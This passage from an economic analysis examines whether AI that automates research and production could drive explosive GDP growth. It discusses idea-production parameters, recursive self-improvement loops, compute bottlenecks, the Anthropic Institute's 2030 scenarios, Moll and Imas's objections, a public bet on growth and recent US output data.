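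If people still did most production, TFP growth of 22% would double output about every two years once capital had caught up, compared with every 30 years at the start. This assumes that λ and β stay constant at growth rates nobody has observed, and that everything else research uses, including laboratories and experiments, grows as fast as the number of AI researchers.

The value of λ may be higher for AI systems than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding effect to a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expands. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way. With λ at 1 and β still at 2.4, r would be 0.42 instead of 0.31.

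### How much harder ideas have become to find

The values of λ and β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studies the American economy and several of its industries, products and firms. The paper treats growth as the product of two factors, the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. In every case it examines, research effort rises substantially while research productivity falls sharply.

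"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort across the whole economy has grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, enough to multiply it by 20 in about 70 years. Technology did not advance any faster, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. These figures imply a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and a β of 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio r = λ/β is almost the same either way, because the long-run record gives a much better estimate of the ratio than of either exponent.

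The study's best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling chip density at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study.

These results support pessimism about productivity growth if the number of researchers depends on population. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would halve in about 33 years. If it grew by 1% a year, like the world's population, TFP growth would settle at 0.31% a year, and output per person would take about 150 years to double.

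The same ratio supports optimism if AI can make research effort grow much faster. Extra research kept bringing progress while effort grew 20-fold, so a further increase should too. But that growth took decades, and effort that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in just over four years. The data can't show whether r would stay the same under such rapid growth.

Moore's law is also more encouraging than the 18-fold increase in researchers suggests. At 6.8% a year, that increase takes about 42 years and amounts to about four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. This makes r about 5 for chips, compared with 0.31 for the economy. The two values measure progress in very different units, though, because a doubling of chip density has never been equivalent to a doubling of economic output.

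### When the researchers are AI systems

Research effort has so far grown separately from the technology it produces. If AI systems did AI research, the two would be linked. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting R in proportion to A in the equation gives

g_A = c × A^(λ−β)

Software progress then accelerates by itself if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. This feedback loop resembles the historical one between population and ideas.

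On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency (how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect the available estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume research effort triples each year, because staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of chips, measured by computing capacity, has grown about 3.3-fold. Applying the assumed tripling to each estimate gives the last column of the table.

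| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | Pretraining (the first main stage of training), largest models | 0.8 |
| × 3 | Pretraining, all models | 1.0 |
| × 3.5 | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| × 10 | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Current estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above the threshold. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without new chips. But Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If the compute they used for experiments grew faster than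 their number, this method overestimates r.

### Feedback through the whole economy

Better AI can also raise output, which pays for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the loops inside research. Growth accelerates if the combined loops are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

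The summary *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at only 13% if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the steady growth rate.

A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose that AI systems do a fraction f of the tasks in production and in research, while the number of people stays constant. The number of AI workers, N, grows with spending on chips, chip quality and software efficiency. Spending rises with output. With r at about 5 for chips and 1 for software,

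g_N = g_Y + (5 + 1) × f × g_N

If f is 13%, each 1% of output growth brings about 4.5% more AI workers. These workers raise output directly, with labour's weight of two thirds, and indirectly through research on everything else, where r is about 0.32. Ordinary capital grows with output and has a weight of one third. Adding these gives

g_Y = g_Y / 3 + (0.67 + 0.32) × f × g_N

The right-hand side exceeds the left, and growth feeds on itself, once f passes about 13%.

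This result depends heavily on past progress in chips. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 29%. If neither chips nor software improved, it would be 68%. The price of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, so the historical value of r for chips may be too high for the next few decades.

The model also uses the Cobb–Douglas function, so the tasks that people keep never limit output. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.3 instead of 1, free and unlimited AI labour in tasks that made up 13% of spending would raise output by only about 22%, even if the freed workers moved to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. One of the four, Anton Korinek,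 has since joined Anthropic's research institute.

Forethought's related essay *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements. Producing more chips has the best odds but is also the slowest loop, because it requires new factories.

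### Compute as a limit on AI research

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is above 1, AI researchers could make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments better. If it is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

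One study estimates how easily compute can replace labour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. The more a company increased its compute per employee in response, the higher the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58.

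A second version of the model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Progress then depends on how many large experiments a company can run, and each one has become more expensive. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

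The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The first estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculate the price of compute differently, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

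If the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking is low, more thinking alone could not speed up AI research without limit. Research would still continue, because the stock of chips is growing fast. If compute and thinking had equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI researchers could at most double research effort without more compute. With λ at 0.75, that doubling would make progress 68% faster.

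### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function for research by asking how much each improvement in AI raises research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. AI progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if

r × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

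They assume r is 1. Past models gained about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute, which makes the last factor 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early coding tools had no clear benefit, while Anthropic's staff recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have taken roughly an elevenfold gain.

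Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they consider it very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2–4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because staff time is only one input to research.

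A higher value of r could reverse the finding that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Published estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the highest estimate in the table, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models did better than human researchers 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Both companies were describing their own products, but OpenAI's figure reflects more than opinion because running AI coders is expensive.

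An acceleration could also be brief, because AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI eliminates the compute that one of them needs, efficiency doubles and then stops rising until the other improves. Faster progress in software might not raise output much either. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the wider range of work the economy needs.

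### Experiments and calendar time

Outside software, researchers also have to build things and wait for results. If each improvement to a product takes a year of thinking and a year of testing, AI that reduced the thinking time to nothing would shorten the cycle from two years to one. The rate of progress could more than double only if each cycle achieved more or the tests took less time.

Shulman replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that researchers could run many trials in parallel and replace others with simulation. Parallel trials help, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the results of individual trials follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Running a hundred times as many trials would raise the gain from each cycle by only about 50%.

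Simulation may be more valuable because it shortens the cycle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and synthetic biology. They also argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and analysing the results. Human drug trials and particle physics experiments are much harder to speed up.

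They add that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could offset slow ones in medicine. That average is a reasonable way to count discoveries but a poor guide to output, because buyers spend little on mathematics and a great deal on health care. The Baumol effect would also increase the weight of the fields that improved most slowly.

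Institutions can add delays beyond the time experiments take. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research on AI itself has similar limits. No number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Training an AI model likewise includes computations that must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also need to divide up the work, avoid duplication and learn from each other's results.

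In Trammell's model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. If that technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and results instantly, but Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain rather than remove the limit.

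MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a version of the idea-production equation in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort instead of a fixed power of it. The two versions give similar results for small changes from today's effort but very different results for large ones. A ten-million-fold increase, as in their conservative scenario, would at first speed up progress about 178,000-fold under the original equation. Under the logarithmic version, the same increase would raise TFP growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, even if ideas became no harder to find.

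If ideas become harder to find (β = 2.4), TFP growth in the logarithmic version reaches only about 5.6% after ten years of fivefold annual growth in research effort. Progress over the decade then totals about 35 years' worth instead of more than 300. TFP growth of about 5.6% would double output about every eight years in an economy where people still did most production.

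## Dated forecasts and the output data of 2025 and 2026

Most of the doubling times given so far depend on machines doing nearly all of the economy's work, with no date for when that will happen. A forecast for 2030 or 2035 also needs assumptions about what AI will be able to do by then and how widely firms will use it.

People at AI companies give the highest figures. At Amodei's 10–15% annual growth, US output would double every five to seven years. Douglas's "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Elon Musk endorsed, would each take a year. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a technological singularity, though he called this outlandish. US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion.

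Anthropic's own economists expected much less from existing AI. According to TIME, they estimated that annual US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points if current models spread through the whole economy within a decade. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, that would double output in 19 years instead of 35.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Clark's $44 trillion matches the most extreme of the three scenarios for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The Anthropic Institute, a part of Anthropic that Clark leads, published the paper, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*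 (2026). Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the model describes, and some of the model's inputs come from records of how customers use Claude. But the paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and the fastest one includes mass unemployment, which does little to promote the technology.

The authors divide the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as one review. AI can help a worker with an instance or do it alone. In both cases the instance becomes cheaper, and the gain in TFP is approximately

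TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a

Here m is the wage-weighted share of tasks that AI affects, d is the fraction of instances of those tasks that firms do with AI, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain on each instance. In the middle scenario, the gain by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI does not do limit output.

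For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set m at 14%, based on work-related use of Claude, and d at 10%, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. AI therefore does about 1.4% of the economy's work at the start of every scenario. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
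| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 15.4% gives a doubling time of 4.5 years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the same doubling time, while the technical paper rounds it to five years for income per person. Growth is much slower in the preceding years. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

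The extreme scenario is close to the case where cognitive labour grows with computing power. In it, AI's share of the economy's work rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months, about as fast as the stock of computing power does now. Korinek and colleagues did not derive that pace from the supply of chips, and their model does not distinguish chips from other capital.

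### What the extreme scenario requires

Total factor productivity is 13% higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI, while GDP is 32% higher. More capital explains most of the difference. The capital stock is 56% larger, and since capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, the addition is worth nearly two years of GDP. Building that much extra capital between mid-2026 and 2030 would take about half of each year's GDP, on top of normal investment. The United States now invests about 13% of GDP in physical capital.

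Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply this much capital. They assume a generous supply because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors can finance on world markets and builders can finish in a year or two. But the world's factories would still have to make the equipment, and half of American GDP is an enormous order. If capital responded a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21% above its no-AI path instead of 32%. Even then, the extra capital would be worth more than a year's GDP.

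The 4.5-year pace could not last either, because AI in this model never does physical work. Workers in occupations that AI does not affect earn 22.6% of all income, and workers as a whole earn 60%. Suppose that cognitive work became free, everyone it displaced found another job and capital caught up completely. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could then rise to at most

(0.60 / 0.226)^(1/(1−0.5)) ≈ 7

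times its no-AI level, which is less than three doublings. An economy growing at the extreme scenario's pace would reach that limit about twelve years after 2030. Growth beyond it would require capable robots, which the model omits. Korinek and colleagues give that omission as the main reason for ending their analysis in 2030.

The model may also underestimate growth because AI speeds up general invention only by enlarging the economy and, with it, the research budget. Korinek and Jones have each worked on other models in which automated research makes growth accelerate. In this model, new ideas raise workers' productivity by just 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The authors say this is probably a lower bound, and Anthropic says more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme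 scenario was a thought experiment, or that the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory, since textbook models produce it once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and their own baseline for that period is 4–5%. They advise thinking in levels and list five assumptions that, in their view, must all hold for growth to reach double digits.

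Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. Cunningham replies that if regulation caused the lag, the rewards for evading the rules or leaving the country would grow as AI became able to produce more. That is plausible for data centres and factories, which can move, but much less so for hospitals and schools, which have to be near the people they serve.

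The experience of poorer countries also suggests that an economy can absorb change quickly. Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that they have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Their firms and governments built, hired and reorganised at that speed. But they were mostly adopting methods that already worked elsewhere, while the first automated economy would have no example to copy.

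Buyers also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, or the Baumol effect will slow growth. Moll and Imas say spending could instead go to messy jobs, services that people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs. Cunningham answers that people have been replacing human-made goods with machine-made ones for 200 years. They once hired the local tailor, furniture-maker and musician, and now buy furniture from a catalogue and listen to recordings. He adds that even if people insisted on human teachers and therapists, the output of every other good would still double each year.

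The history is good evidence that people can give up a preference for human work when the alternative is cheap enough. His other point is not enough to support the GDP forecast, because human services that took most of people's spending and did not grow would still hold down GDP growth, unless the economy kept investing heavily.

The third condition is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total wages in 2030 are only 0.5% higher than they would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Revenue from sales becomes somebody's income, so there would be enough income to buy the output, but most of the extra income would go to owners of capital. If they saved it and firms did not invest those savings, sales would fall short of what the economy could produce.

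The most convincing reply is that investment could provide much of the demand. In an economy building power plants, chip factories and robots as fast as it can, demand for steel matters more than demand for restaurant meals. The net return on capital also rises from 6.5% to 8.3% in the extreme scenario, which gives firms a reason to build. But firms invest because they expect eventual customers, and a wave of layoffs could deter them before the boom began. The model cannot test this because it omits the loop in which job losses reduce spending and lead to more job losses.

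Governments could use transfers to make up for weak demand. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. No government has responded to a new technology with transfers on that scale. Weak demand could therefore delay fast growth for years, but policy can address it, unlike a shortage of copper.

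Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value. The damage would have to be large and recurrent to rule out double-digit growth by itself. If output would otherwise grow by 15% a year, a single attack that permanently removed 4% of it would set output back by less than four months. Attacks would have to remove another 4% every year to bring growth down to about 10%. A smaller loss could still slow the spread of automation if it made firms stop trusting AI with important work.

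The last assumption, that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively, isn't strictly necessary for double-digit growth. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any extra progress in general technology, and Binder's estimate of output doubling in about a year uses existing production methods. AI itself would still have to improve very fast, and Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

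### A bet on growth through 2033

Moll has staked $40,000 on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the five participants agreed in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession cannot decide the bet.

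The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, odds that imply a 20% chance of such growth. Their estimate may be higher, since money would probably be worth less to them in an economy growing that fast. If growth reached 12% a year, Amodei's forecast would be right, but Moll would still win the bet. If the extreme scenario came true on schedule, Moll would lose by early 2030.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

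Forecasters outside the AI companies mostly expect little change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, which doubles output in 28 years.

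The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), growth would then be 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate that would double output in 20 years, and only 55% of adults would be in the labour force. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes growth under the fastest scenarios as the highest since the Second World War. The median of 3.5% would be well below that, because the United States grew by about 4.3% a year in the late 1990s.

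Disagreement about AI's abilities explains only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. Nearly all the variation comes from disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, so better predictions of AI progress would do little to make the forecasts agree.

Cunningham argues that the experts' answers do not fit the survey's rapid-progress scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or even days, and can control a robot in any home in the world. Another 20 years of progress would follow before 2050. Yet the experts expected annual growth over 2025–2050 to be only 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

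An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for 25 years makes output 45% higher. Under the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.3, output could reach 2.7 times its starting level even if AI did only half of all tasks, as long as people moved to the other half. The forecast therefore makes sense only if most of AI's ability goes unused for decades or the gains from using it are very small.

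Some respondents told Cunningham that their forecasts were moderate because such powerful AI might also reduce GDP. He points out that their pessimistic forecasts, the values they thought growth had a 90% chance of exceeding, were also higher under rapid progress. If they had feared a collapse, those values should have been lower.

The economists mostly cited slow adoption and other drags on growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in measured productivity. They also cited limited supplies of energy and chips, and expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. These are good reasons to expect a delay beyond 2030. They are less convincing for 2050, because they depend on AI that can do most jobs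 spreading as slowly as machines that needed people to redesign factories and learn new skills.

The public's expectations about AI also imply faster growth than people forecast directly. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not about growth. When they put the answers into their model, the median growth rate was 5.3% a year, which would double output in 13 years. People who forecast growth directly in the other survey gave about half that rate.

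One explanation is that people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy. Another is that the model overstates how much AI use raises output. Answers also varied widely around the median, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it. The calculation covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions it needed.

### Why two estimates from 2024 differ tenfold

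Economists who use the same method can reach very different estimates. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both results come from multiplying four numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
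|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for AI exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, although no input differs by more than a factor of three, because the differences all point the same way and multiply together. The share of tasks that AI could affect contributes most to the gap. With the long-run multiplier of 1.5 for extra investment, Acemoglu's estimate adds 0.1 points to annual output growth and Aghion and Bunel's adds about one point. Starting from growth of 2%, output would double in 33 years with Acemoglu's estimate and 23 with Aghion and Bunel's.

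Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will do 4.6% of the economy's work after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. These shares are close to the 4% and 30% in Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios, although the definitions are not identical. The extreme scenario reaches 30% within six years and assumes a much larger gain on each task, so its TFP gain is twice Aghion and Bunel's. MIT Stone Center averages that gain over the six years to get 2.1 points a year, but the gain accelerates, and in the last year TFP growth is about six points higher than it would be without AI.

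The formula does not include the number of AI workers, so it cannot show how fast an automated economy would double. Even if AI did Aghion and Bunel's 30% of the work at no cost, TFP would rise by 17% once, and further growth would require AI to take over more tasks. A low estimate for one decade also does not rule out a large change later. According to Fortune, Acemoglu was one of more than 200 people who signed an open letter in July 2026 that called the coming transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

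### Forecasts from compute and investment

Epoch AI tries to derive the speed of automation, instead of assuming it, with its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model. In the model, investment pays for compute, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that AI-driven growth takes off in the model more easily than expected and justifies much larger investments than companies now make. This structure suits the question of compute-driven growth better than a fixed list of tasks does. However, the model's dates depend on how much compute each task requires, and estimates of that differ by factors of a thousand or more.

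*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, from the policy research organisation RAND, compares two simulated futures for 2025–2045 instead of setting dates for automation. It finds that an economy with independent AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool. If the slower economy grew by 2% a year, the faster one would double every 12 years. RAND also describes the economy with agents as nearly four times larger by 2045, but a constant gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large as the tool-only economy. A few extremely fast simulation runs could raise the average enough to explain the discrepancy.

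In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investors' behaviour to estimate extra cumulative GDP growth of between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. Spread over four years and added to normal growth of 2%, the low figure gives a doubling time of about 22 years and the high one about five and a half. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, a doubling every ten years, with substantial risk. The range is wide because their scenarios cover the variety of industry forecasts. Heavy investment also reflects investors' hopes, which could be wrong.

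### What the output data show

Official growth figures do not yet show a clear break. Output grew 2.1% in 2025, then at annual rates of 2.2% and 4.3% in the second and third quarters of 2026. At the average of those two quarterly rates, output would double in about 22 years. Estimates of labour productivity growth in 2025 range from about 1.9% to 2.7%.

AI can affect these figures in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to use it to produce more. For example, building a data centre counts as investment in the year it happens. If a firm spends $100 million on one, including $60 million on imported equipment, GDP rises by $40 million. This spending adds to growth only while it is increasing. If data-centre construction rose from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, with the same import share, it would add 0.4 percentage points to that year's growth. If it then stayed at 2%, it would add almost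 nothing the following year.

The Anthropic Institute's model omits this effect of data-centre construction on demand. In its substantial scenario, about 2 points of the 5.4% growth are ordinary growth, and the rest comes from using AI. Growth of 4.3% in one quarter is therefore not a sign that the economy is approaching that scenario.

Official statistics miss much of the AI boom's income from chip design. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other companies make them abroad. Epoch AI estimates in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that official figures omit most of the company's US-generated income and so understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Growth of 2.4% instead of 2.1% would shorten the doubling time from 33 years to 29. The gap could reach two percentage points by 2028, enough to change the apparent trend. Correcting it would raise measured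 US income from supplying AI without showing that the firms buying the chips have become more productive.

The gain from using AI is probably still too small to see. With Korinek and colleagues' readings for mid-2026, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25–0.4% since 2024, or 0.1–0.2 points a year. The two estimates of productivity growth for 2025 differ by 0.8 points, several times that annual gain. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios also barely differ before 2028, so growth of 2.1% in 2025 fits all of them equally well.
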